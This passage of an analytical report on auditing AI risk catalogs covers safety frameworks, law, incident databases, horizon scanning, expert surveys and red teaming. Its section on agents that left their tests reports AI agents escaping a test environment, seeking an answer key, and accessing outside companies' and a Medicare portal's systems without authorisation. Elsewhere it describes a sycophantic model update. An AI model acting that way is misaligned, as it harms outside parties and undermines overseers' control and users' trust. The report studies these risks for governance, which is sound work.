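The first version of OpenAI's framework, in December 2023, covered self-improvement within a wider category called "model autonomy", which also included a model copying itself out of the company's control. In April 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement one of its three tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The company had decided that the danger needed its own measurements, and an auditor would want to split the MIT row for the same reason.

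The three companies were well placed to notice the risk because they were doing the research. They also have an interest in how people see the risk, and each wrote its own thresholds and can change them. An entry in one of these documents is good evidence that experts took the risk seriously at that date, but weaker evidence that anyone is controlling it.

These company safety frameworks were unlikely to get AI-driven AI research into the MIT catalog. Slattery and colleagues wanted documents that classify risks, so they excluded documents about how organisations assess them. The company frameworks are mostly about assessment and cover only a handful of dangers. The exclusion makes sense for a review of taxonomies, but it left out the documents that listed this risk most clearly.

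Auditors could avoid this problem with little effort by reading the headings of the main company frameworks before they start and adding any risk that their catalog merges or omits. This would have worked for AI-driven AI research from the day the MIT repository went online.

### Internal use in Californian and European law

AI-driven AI research happens mostly inside companies, often with unreleased models. A law that applies only when a product goes on sale could miss it completely.

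Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal deployments. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as mass casualties from a weapon or a model evading its developer's control, and doesn't name AI-driven AI research as a danger. A company whose models were rapidly improving their successors would have to report this only if it thought one of the listed outcomes might follow.

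The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a separate item among the capabilities that developers should consider when identifying systemic risks. Developers must also tell the AI Office how they use a model, including whether they use it to develop other models. An auditor with a row for AI-driven AI research would credit the Code but not California's SB 53, which has clearer rules on internal use and would do better on a row for that.

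It is now in dispute how far EU law applies to AI companies' internal testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that in October 2026 the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the exemption may also cover much AI-driven AI research, since companies do much of it before a model goes on the market. The Code would still name the risk, so an auditor scoring its text would still count the risk as covered.

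EU regulators are at least following AI-driven AI research. On 16 November 2026 the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on recent developments in AI capabilities, AI incidents and the automation of AI research and development (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported that month. Neither ban is law. If Congress passed a detailed ban on recursive self-improvement, the federal audit's count of documents with good coverage of dangerous capabilities would rise from 40 to 41, the same increase as for another detailed bill on bioweapons.

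## What incidents and rival catalogs reveal

Auditors can check a catalog for gaps by trying to sort harms that AI has already caused into its categories, or by comparing it with a list that somebody else made independently. Either check can reveal a missing risk, but only if the person doing the sorting may add a category when nothing fits.

### What developers, researchers and news reports emphasise

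*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers describe with those in the MIT repository and in recorded incidents. The developers' risks come from model cards, the documents that describe AI models shared on the website Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations. About 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the default template blank.

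The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risk, many copied from card to card. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the risks, then removed duplicates to get a catalog of 2,863. GPT-4o also sorted the risks into the seven MIT domains. On the MIT repository's own entries, the same sorting method matched the MIT group's manual sorting 83% of the time.

They then compared all 37,401 mentions with an early version of the MIT repository and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures and harms. The 40% in the first row is 100% minus the repository's other shares.

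| MIT domain | Model cards | MIT repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system safety and failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

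Developers wrote mostly about bias and errors, which they can see when they test a model, and very little about how other people might misuse it. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for misuse and misinformation. The numbers support this well for developers and misuse. For researchers, the gap on misuse is only 17% against 22%, and an auditor using the MIT catalog would look for fraud anyway, because a risk needs only one row in the catalog to get into an audit, however rarely researchers mention it.

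Every domain has at least one item in each of the three sources. But GPT-4o had to choose among the MIT categories, so this coding could not have revealed a missing category.

Rao and colleagues inadvertently showed the effect of a missing category when they also sorted the model-card risks into an older Google DeepMind taxonomy, which has no category for system failures. Risks that fitted nowhere else ended up under "representation and toxicity", which grew to more than 62% of the total. In the MIT taxonomy, the corresponding category holds 44%, and system failures hold 37%. Someone who saw only the DeepMind version would overestimate how much developers focused on bias and offensive content.

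### Lists built from incidents

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. They started with a combined list of harms from earlier taxonomies and revised it as they went through the incidents.

Their finished list has 41 harms, and only one was new to them. They call it "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that AI-generated material swamps a place meant for human work. For example, several magazines closed their online submissions because editors could not keep up with low-quality AI-generated stories.

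The incidents changed the list of causes more. Li and colleagues had started from a taxonomy of engineering failures. But many incidents came from how people used a system that was working normally, so the researchers added categories such as "undisclosed or unwelcome use", which they applied 80 times. Malicious use was the most common cause, at 198.

One of the 41 harms was new, which suggests that earlier taxonomies described the reported harms of generative AI quite well. This is weaker evidence about harms in general, because people who start with a long list of categories may fit an odd case into an existing category instead of creating a new one.

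The new harm also took a long time to reach the MIT repository. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed submissions in February 2023, Li and colleagues published their paper in May 2025, and the MIT group added the paper that December, 34 months after the closure.

*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) presents LILAC, a list built at MITRE, the non-profit that also maintains the ATLAS catalog of attacks. Stanley and Lettie found 135 incidents through a keyword search, kept the 52 in which something a chatbot wrote had caused harm or could have, and grouped similar cases into categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes LILAC as based on 135 incidents, which is the number before this selection.

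Stanley and Lettie developed LILAC's ten categories without using NIST's generative AI profile, then compared the two lists. As in capture-recapture, this independence makes the comparison more informative than one between catalogs that copy each other. Nine of NIST's twelve risk areas had a counterpart in LILAC. The three without one were environmental impacts, intellectual property, and problems with components from outside suppliers.

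LILAC also had a category, missing from NIST, for chatbots that make commitments their owners never intended. In one incident, a chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1. The MIT catalog would probably put the incident under false information or lack of robustness, but rules on accuracy don't settle whether the seller has to honour the price.

LILAC's omissions depend partly on its makers' choices. Stanley and Lettie excluded incidents that were only about how companies obtained training data, a source of many copyright disputes. Li and colleagues did not exclude these, and they found 86 incidents involving problematic collection or use of data. Environmental harm was also unlikely to appear in LILAC, since no single chatbot reply causes a noticeable amount of it.

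Even in LILAC, Stanley and Lettie relied on published studies for the category of biased recommendations, because no incident in the database supported it.

Both groups therefore found something new, but most of their findings fit existing categories. When the MIT group added the two papers in December 2025, it created no row for either new finding.

### Checking one catalog against another

Galdon Clavell and colleagues looked for the categories in their own Eticas taxonomy, including agents, in 18 outside frameworks. This kind of coverage map can show gaps in the other frameworks but not in the Eticas taxonomy, because the map has no row for a subject that Eticas omitted.

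Suppose one catalog lists fraud and bias, and another lists bias and copyright. Someone who checks whether each risk in the first catalog also appears in the second will find that the second omits fraud. They won't discover that the first omits copyright unless they also check the second catalog's risks against the first.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore also ran what they call a completeness check, looking in their own taxonomy for each of the twelve risk areas in NIST's profile. The taxonomy covered seven directly and four partly, but did not cover intellectual property. The team chose NIST's profile because it is a short, fixed list organised by type of risk, and because Eticas had no part in writing it. Eticas did the matching itself, so the four partial matches depend on its judgment of its own work.

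The company doesn't plan to add a category for intellectual property. Its taxonomy already includes leaks of confidential information, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that testing a system can't settle questions of copyright or patents. They prefer to acknowledge the gap rather than claim a weak match. That is sensible for a company that tests systems, but an auditor of laws would need the category because laws can easily address copyright.

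The same check would be useful on the MIT catalog. One of its rows mentions the loss of confidential intellectual property, and another covers the effect of AI-generated art and music on human creators. Neither description mentions copyright, so a scorer would have to guess where to put a law on training models with copyrighted books.

A completeness check can reveal a missing risk only if the other list includes it. NIST's profile has no area for agents, so Eticas would have got the same result if its own catalog had omitted agents too. An auditor can reduce this problem by checking a catalog against several lists from different kinds of makers. For instance, a check against LILAC would show whether the catalog covers unintended commitments, while a check against NIST's profile would not.

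### Agents that left their tests

In January 2025, fewer than 1% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues studied (at most eight cases) involved an AI system pursuing its own goals. Ranking risks by past incidents would have put this one near the bottom.

In May 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test began trying to escape the test environment. According to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test*, they reached Hugging Face while looking for an answer key, and the activity went unnoticed for a time. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in an automatically compiled incident monitor, also names Modal, a cloud computing company. The harm in these cases was unauthorised access to other companies' systems.

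The next month, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government said the agent had reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was doing a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

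Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had found evidence that OpenAI's agent saw anyone's personal records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in September. The known damage was small, but officials were worried that the agent had accessed a system without permission and that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them.

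eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during tests. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, Fortune reported that month.

Existing catalogs already included these harms. The MIT row on AI systems pursuing their own goals mentions reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Looking for the answer key is a clear example. The row on dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence. OWASP's entry on "excessive agency" and OpenAI's own safety framework, both from 2023, covered related dangers.

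The setting was less familiar. A company was testing its agents partly to find out how dangerous they were, and the test harmed outsiders. That setting makes the incident an emerging risk by IRGC's definition, even though reward hacking and hacking are both old. An auditor could still have warned that few federal documents mention AI systems pursuing their own goals.

### Risks before deployment

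The Hugging Face breach happened before deployment, a stage that existing catalogs mostly neglect. When Slattery and colleagues coded risks by timing, they placed only 13% at that stage, or roughly 190 of 1,480 entries. The Medicare breach would count as a pre-deployment case only if OpenAI was still testing the model. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between pre-deployment and post-deployment is often blurred, because companies continually release, retrain and update models.

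Nobody knows what the right share would be, so 13% doesn't prove that researchers pay too little attention to this stage. Audits create a more practical problem by scoring documents by subdomain and ignoring timing. A law with strict rules on cyber-offence gets the top score even if it applies only to products already on sale. An auditor could fix this by giving each document two scores in every row, one for released systems and one for systems in development. That would double the number of scores, but a language model could produce them at little expense.

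The EU AI Act shows why the second score matters. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Whether the Act applies to the 2026 cases may depend on how regulators read those two provisions.

Companies can argue that they ran their tests in closed environments and that any contact with the outside world was accidental. The Act's definition supports this argument, because it describes real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, that is hard to describe as a planned trial. The counterargument is that an exemption for laboratory work should end when the work affects people outside the laboratory. The exemption would also be harder to claim if the agent ran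 on a model that was already on sale.

The European Commission may soon formally examine the dispute. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

### A known risk that nobody tested for

OpenAI had a very different kind of failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

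Researchers at Anthropic had been measuring sycophancy in language models since 2022, so the risk was already known. But OpenAI's pre-release tests did not cover it, as the company admitted in May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. A model update did well on the tests OpenAI ran, and a trial group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The company later added sycophancy to its release tests.

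OpenAI's tests omitted sycophancy, much as a risk catalog can omit a risk. But adding sycophancy to the MIT repository would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had then written a test for it. Some incidents therefore reveal a delay between research and practice that a catalog's makers can't shorten by themselves.

### Harms that reach the records late or never

Incident records depend on someone noticing a harm and disclosing it. After the first escapes, OpenAI and outside experts searched old logs for more, according to a Reuters report carried by CTech. Known cases may therefore be concentrated in May and June partly because of which logs they searched. Li and colleagues note that companies have little reason to publish problems that arise during development and testing. Until 2026, almost no such incidents were on record, but that was poor evidence that they were rare.

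Press attention distorts the records too. Li and colleagues expect databases to contain too many deepfakes, which make good stories, and too few cases of people secretly using AI at work or university. Both of their sources also define an incident as a single event, so a gradual harm, such as doctors losing skill because they rely on AI, may never appear. This is one reason socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the MIT repository but only 4% of incidents. It also makes a low incident count a bad reason to remove a row.

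The most serious limit concerns catastrophes that have not happened yet. Suppose an AI disaster has a 7% chance of occurring each year. The chance of ten years without one is 0.93^10, or about 48%. Even if the yearly chance were 26%, ten years would pass without a disaster about 5% of the time. A clean record over a decade therefore can't rule out a very high risk, and it is even weaker evidence of low risk when the systems at the end of the decade are far more capable than those at the start.

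Smaller failures sometimes provide a warning before a disaster. The agents that searched for an answer key did little lasting damage, and OpenAI slowed some of its training for about two weeks to add security measures. But some disasters may have no milder precursor, and for those an auditor needs a catalog entry that someone wrote from reasoning alone.

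## Horizon scanning and expert panels

Other fields also need warnings about harms that nobody has recorded yet. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* gives the example of biofuels, whose arrival in North America and Europe was a sudden change for conservationists. Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of developments that few people yet recognise. Conservationists, health services and food regulators have used it for years, and some have later checked how well it worked.

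### How a scan works

Methods vary, but a scan usually goes through six steps:

1. Panel members collect weak signals, which are early and often ambiguous signs of change, from colleagues, news stories, patents and new research.
2. The organisers merge duplicates and remove anything the field already knows well.
3. Each member privately scores the remaining issues for novelty, likelihood and possible impact.
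4. The panel discusses the issues with the highest scores and challenges weak evidence.
5. Members score again, and the organisers publish the top issues.
6. Years later, somebody checks what became of them.

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026) is the seventeenth annual scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife. Its panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers scored 96 issues, discussed the top 35 at a workshop, and published 15.

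A panel can accept much thinner evidence than a risk catalog does. A risk enters the MIT repository only after somebody has included it in a structured framework, but a panel member can propose a single news story. A horizon scanner could have proposed the closure of Clarkesworld's submissions the week it happened, instead of 34 months later.

A horizon-scanning panel looks for questions that nobody is asking yet, whereas a forecaster answers a question that someone has already posed, such as what share of a set of mathematics problems AI models will solve by December. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) explains that scanners in health care often search "beyond the known domain", while literature reviewers begin by defining their topic.

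*Conservation issues on the horizon* (Applied Ecologists Blog, 2019) says the conservation scan's organisers prefer specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, to vague worries that most people have already heard. They also want a realistic chance that the issue will matter. By that standard, "AI may harm professional skills" is a poor entry. A good one would be "junior lawyers stop learning to draft contracts because AI writes the first version", which an auditor could also turn into a row much more easily.

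Scans can be cheap. The conservation scan had an annual budget of £9,000 and often cost less, though that figure presumably excludes most of the panel's time.

Schmidt and colleagues built a tool for sifting documents that, in simulations, saved reviewers about 65% of their reading while still finding 95% of the relevant items. It ranks documents higher when they resemble ones a person has already marked as relevant. This is a sensible way to find similar items, but it may rank an unfamiliar signal near the bottom because the signal resembles nothing marked so far. Anyone who uses such a tool to look for new AI risks should also read a random sample of the documents it ranks lowest.

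### The track record

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) looked at what had happened to the 15 issues from the first global conservation scan in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become important and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

That is a good result for issues the panel had chosen partly because they were obscure, but the assessment was not independent. Eight of the nine reviewers had helped write the original scan, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues). The reviewers judged each issue by how it had developed in scientific papers and news reports, which leaves plenty of room for opinion about what counts as "moderate".

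The tally also leaves out important developments that the panel never listed, because the reviewers started from the panel's 15 issues. The only misses they could count were listed issues that came to nothing. A coverage audit has the same limit. To find the omissions, someone would have to list the decade's most important developments without looking at the scan, then check how many the panel had named.

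Health researchers have come closer to a proper test. The UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre predicted which new medical technologies would have a large impact. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated those predictions like diagnostic test results, comparing them with expert opinion three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that experts later judged to have had a large impact, and dismissed 73% of the rest. But only 14% of the technologies it flagged were judged to have had a large impact.

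These figures are compatible because few technologies matter. The percentages imply roughly the following for every 100 technologies:

| | Turned out to matter | Did not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted a large impact | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Centre predicted little impact | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About six in seven warnings were therefore false alarms. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how people respond to the warnings. A false alarm could be expensive for a hospital that trains staff and sets money aside, while an auditor who adds a provisional row needs only a few hundred more scores from a language model. The bigger problem is for the audit's readers, who may overlook four serious gaps among 25 that don't matter.

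Simpson and colleagues caution that the experts' later opinions are an imperfect standard, which may have biased the results. They also note that health services may respond to a warning by limiting a technology's use, which can make the warning look wrong. Similarly, if a government read about an AI risk in a scan and prevented it, a later reviewer might count the issue as a false alarm. The detection rate of 71% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%.

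A newer evaluation, from Spain, gives some idea of how much notice a scan can provide. The country's RedETS programme flagged 338 medical technologies between 2016 and 2023. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) found that 31% of those from the programme's main sources later received a full assessment, and that the scanners had spotted all of these three years beforehand. A full assessment shows that officials took an interest, which is weaker evidence than an effect on patients.

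According to *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023), horizon scanners for medicines in England can consult clinical trial registries and a database where drug companies enter forthcoming medicines. Even with these sources, about 20% of the 693 medicines they passed on for appraisal between 2017 and 2021 were later dropped or put on hold, mostly because of company decisions. AI developers keep no comparable public register of the capabilities they are working on.

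Food regulators offer the closest parallel to a risk catalog. *2025 EFSA Annual Report Emerging Risks and Horizon Scanning Activities* (Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Food Safety Authority considered 55 topics and had expert networks assess 25 of them. The networks classed four as emerging risks, rejected four, and decided that 17 needed more information. All four emerging risks were known hazards to which people had new or greater exposure. One was a toxin in home-fermented food. It had killed someone in North America, and warmer conditions make it more likely.

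The AI incidents of 2026 similarly involved an old hazard (hacking) in a new setting (a company's own tests). The authority publishes its 17 undecided topics with a note on what evidence is missing, so anyone can see which dangers are waiting for a decision. An AI risk catalog could include a provisional list that works the same way.

Naming a danger early doesn't guarantee that people will understand its consequences. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that its 2020 predecessor identified the risk of diseases spreading from animals to people before the Covid-19 pandemic, but did not cover what a pandemic would do to conservation itself. A catalog might similarly list multi-agent risks without anyone having worked out what they would mean for, say, electricity markets.

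### Scans and alerts for AI

In autumn 2023, the UK government set out five scenarios for AI in 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, the annex later added to the MIT repository. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how safe it is. In one, called "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose interest. In another, developers release capable but unpredictable open-source models, and accidents and misuse follow.

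Three years later, the slow scenario already looks wrong. The scenario about unpredictable models was partly right. AI agents caused accidents in 2026, but the best-known cases involved agents that large companies were testing, not models that anyone could download. The officials presented the scenarios as aids to planning and did not say which was most likely. That was reasonable, but scenarios ranging from disappointing to rapid progress will almost always include something that comes true, so they are a weak test of foresight.

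Some useful warnings about AI come from scans of other subjects. The South African panel wanted to alert authorities to the use of AI in environmental impact assessments, the studies that officials use to decide whether a project may go ahead. The 2026 global scan by Sutherland and colleagues identified tiny, low-power AI systems that could transform wildlife monitoring. The MIT repository excludes documents about a single sector, so a catalog maker who follows its rules would miss both scans. Reading the published scans of a dozen other fields each year would take perhaps a few days and partly make up for that exclusion.

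The best-known expert assessment of AI, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a review of evidence than to a horizon scan. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

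For the 2026 edition, published in February, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities". It has eight chapters on risks:

- criminal uses of AI-generated content
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on jobs
- effects on human autonomy

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the new one leaves to other bodies such as a United Nations panel. An auditor who used the chapters as a catalog would therefore stop reporting gaps on those four subjects, even though they are no less serious than before. None of the eight chapters is devoted to AI-driven AI research, but Bengio and colleagues say in their summary that it could make capabilities improve much faster by 2030.

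A yearly report on AI also ages quickly. The same group published two shorter updates between editions, in October and November 2025. The February 2026 edition reported that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but it was soon out of date. By December, leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. The panel doesn't need a catalog entry to raise an alert, so in principle it could report a danger that nobody has listed.

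The conditions for an alert suit some dangers much better than others, because an alert has to concern a general-purpose model and a risk that the experts can already identify. The panel would have a clear case if one company's model could help people make a weapon, but it would struggle to decide which model to name if thousands of pricing agents built on different models slowly learned to keep prices high. The EU did not need an alert to learn about the agents that left their tests in 2026, because the companies disclosed those cases themselves.

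### What the MIT group asked its experts

The vulnerability ratings that Hung and colleagues compared with US federal documents came from a larger survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

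The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

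| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organisation are to each risk, and judged who is responsible for dealing with it. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models.

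All of these ratings use the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, and Saeri and colleagues describe no way for an expert to add another. When asked about their greatest worries, participants could choose up to three subdomains from the same list. They could explain their ratings in writing, but they were not asked what was missing from the list.

Saeri and colleagues chose the list partly because they considered it exhaustive and wanted to represent the full range of risks. But its makers compiled it from earlier lists, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its categories may omit some outcomes and that some catastrophes do not fit neatly into any one of them.

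The survey therefore can't supply an auditor with new rows. A single open-ended question, such as "Which serious risk is not on this list?", would have turned it into a small horizon scan with more than ten times as many people as the conservation panel. The next round of any such survey should include one. In the meantime, someone could apply open coding to the experts' written comments to look for dangers that fit none of the 24 categories.

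Broad rows obscure specific risks here too. Dangerous capabilities received the highest figure in the table, 21.5%, but that doesn't show how worried the experts were about AI-driven AI research, which is only one part of the row. The panel also included few of the people who knew most about this research. Of the 227 participants whose type of employer Saeri and colleagues report, nine worked at a leading AI company.

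AI welfare is an example of a risk that the questions didn't fit. The scale of harm covered damage to people, property, institutions and the environment, but not harm to an AI system. The experts struggled to apply the scale to AI welfare, and Saeri and colleagues left those results out of their main figures. They warn readers not to take the low ratings as a judgment that the subject is unimportant.

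### Imagined disasters with estimated costs

Carpenter and colleagues propose a method they call dark speculation for dangers that have no precedent. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. A separate team of insurance underwriters gives each story a probability and a range of losses. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams repeat the process as they learn more.

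The precedent comes from terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but an insurer could look up which buildings and workers it covered in that area and add up the claims.

Carpenter and colleagues represent the total loss over a period with a standard insurance formula:

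X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss is the yearly rate of catastrophes times the average loss. If underwriters thought a scenario had a 1 in 200 chance each year and would cost $40 billion on average, the expected loss would be $200 million a year, but an analyst who looked only at past events would enter zero if the scenario had never happened.

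A description of how a particular AI failure might unfold is more useful to an auditor than a numerical estimate. Once a team has written one, a catalog maker can add the failure to the catalog and an auditor can check whether any law addresses it. Even simple exercises of this kind would help, because most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026).

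There is more reason to doubt the numbers. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked what they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely that was, so the exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal. For AI, likelihood is harder to estimate than losses, because underwriters usually rely on records of past claims and have none for an unprecedented disaster.

Detail can also mislead, because adding specifics to a story can only make it less likely to come true exactly as written, yet under support theory people tend to find an event more probable when a description spells out its parts. Carpenter and colleagues want detailed stories and expect the detail to expose implausible ones, which would restrain excessive pessimism. It might just as well make unlikely stories convincing. Keeping the underwriters independent of the writers, as the proposal recommends, should help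 somewhat. A simple experiment could test for this effect by giving one group of underwriters a short version of a scenario and another group a long version. So far, the case for dark speculation rests on theory and a mathematical model.

### Blind spots, weak evidence and slow expectations

The issues a panel finds depend on what its members are able to notice. The South African authors think the make-up of their group influenced its choice of issues, and suggest that future panels include farmers, industry and people with indigenous and local knowledge. In the MIT survey, 79% of participants whose region is known were from Europe or North America, and two people were from Africa. Organisers can widen a panel fairly easily. The *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* had 38 participants from 13 countries, while an earlier scan in 2017 had 27 from the UK and the US.

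A panel's diversity doesn't help if all its members expect the wrong future. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

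Members of a horizon-scanning panel are forecasting whenever they score how likely an issue is to matter soon. Someone who thinks a capability is twenty years away will give a low score to any danger that depends on it, and the panel will then drop the issue. The emerging risks most likely to be dropped this way are those that arrive with fast progress. Organisers could keep the rejected issues, such as the 81 that the 2026 conservation scan's panel didn't publish, and score them again every year.

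Todd's result doesn't show that the experts in the MIT survey underestimated harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The experts could have underestimated AI progress and still exaggerated the damage a given system would do. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the percentages are best used to compare risks with one another.

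Officials can also undo a good scan by demanding too much proof. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* criticises British government scanning for relying so heavily on robust evidence that it struggles to find "unknown unknowns". Food safety scientists are similarly reluctant to identify risks from weak signals and uncertain models, according to *Emerging risks identification on food and feed*. This reluctance is understandable, given that six in seven of the British health warnings were false. But by the time the evidence is robust, a risk will probably have appeared in an ordinary research paper, and the scan will have saved little time.

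The main strength of panels is that they can consider dangers before there is any system to test. They can also consider harms that develop across a whole society, which testers will have trouble finding. No test of a single model would show power gradually concentrating in a few companies, or a profession losing its skills over a generation. A panel can describe either today by reasoning alone, as I. J. Good did in 1965 when he described machines that design better machines.

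## Red teaming for hazards nobody listed

Some dangers appear only when people use a real system and it does something no panel had thought of. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave, so that its developer can fix the problem first. Most red teamers test for a harm somebody has already listed, such as help with making a weapon. In open-ended red teaming, as Stelling and colleagues define it, testers try to discover "previously unknown risks or risk pathways".

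A tester looking for a listed harm knows in advance what counts as failure, so they can report a rate, such as 3 harmful answers in 500 attempts. In open-ended testing, somebody has to read the transcripts and decide what is strange. This is the same difference as between closed and open coding, applied to a system's behaviour instead of a set of laws.

### From an odd result to a repeatable test

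Organisers usually start by recruiting testers with different languages, jobs and backgrounds, because people tend to test for hazards they already know about. They keep the instructions loose, then group the results that look odd. They name any group that fits no existing category and write a test for it that others can repeat on the next model.

In an early version of this at Anthropic in 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues asked crowdworkers to make language models behave badly and let them decide how. They collected 38,961 attempts, and the harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical suggestions. In 2024 OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation. During testing, the model occasionally began to imitate the voice of the person talking to it, which a list of harms written for text chatbots would not have included.

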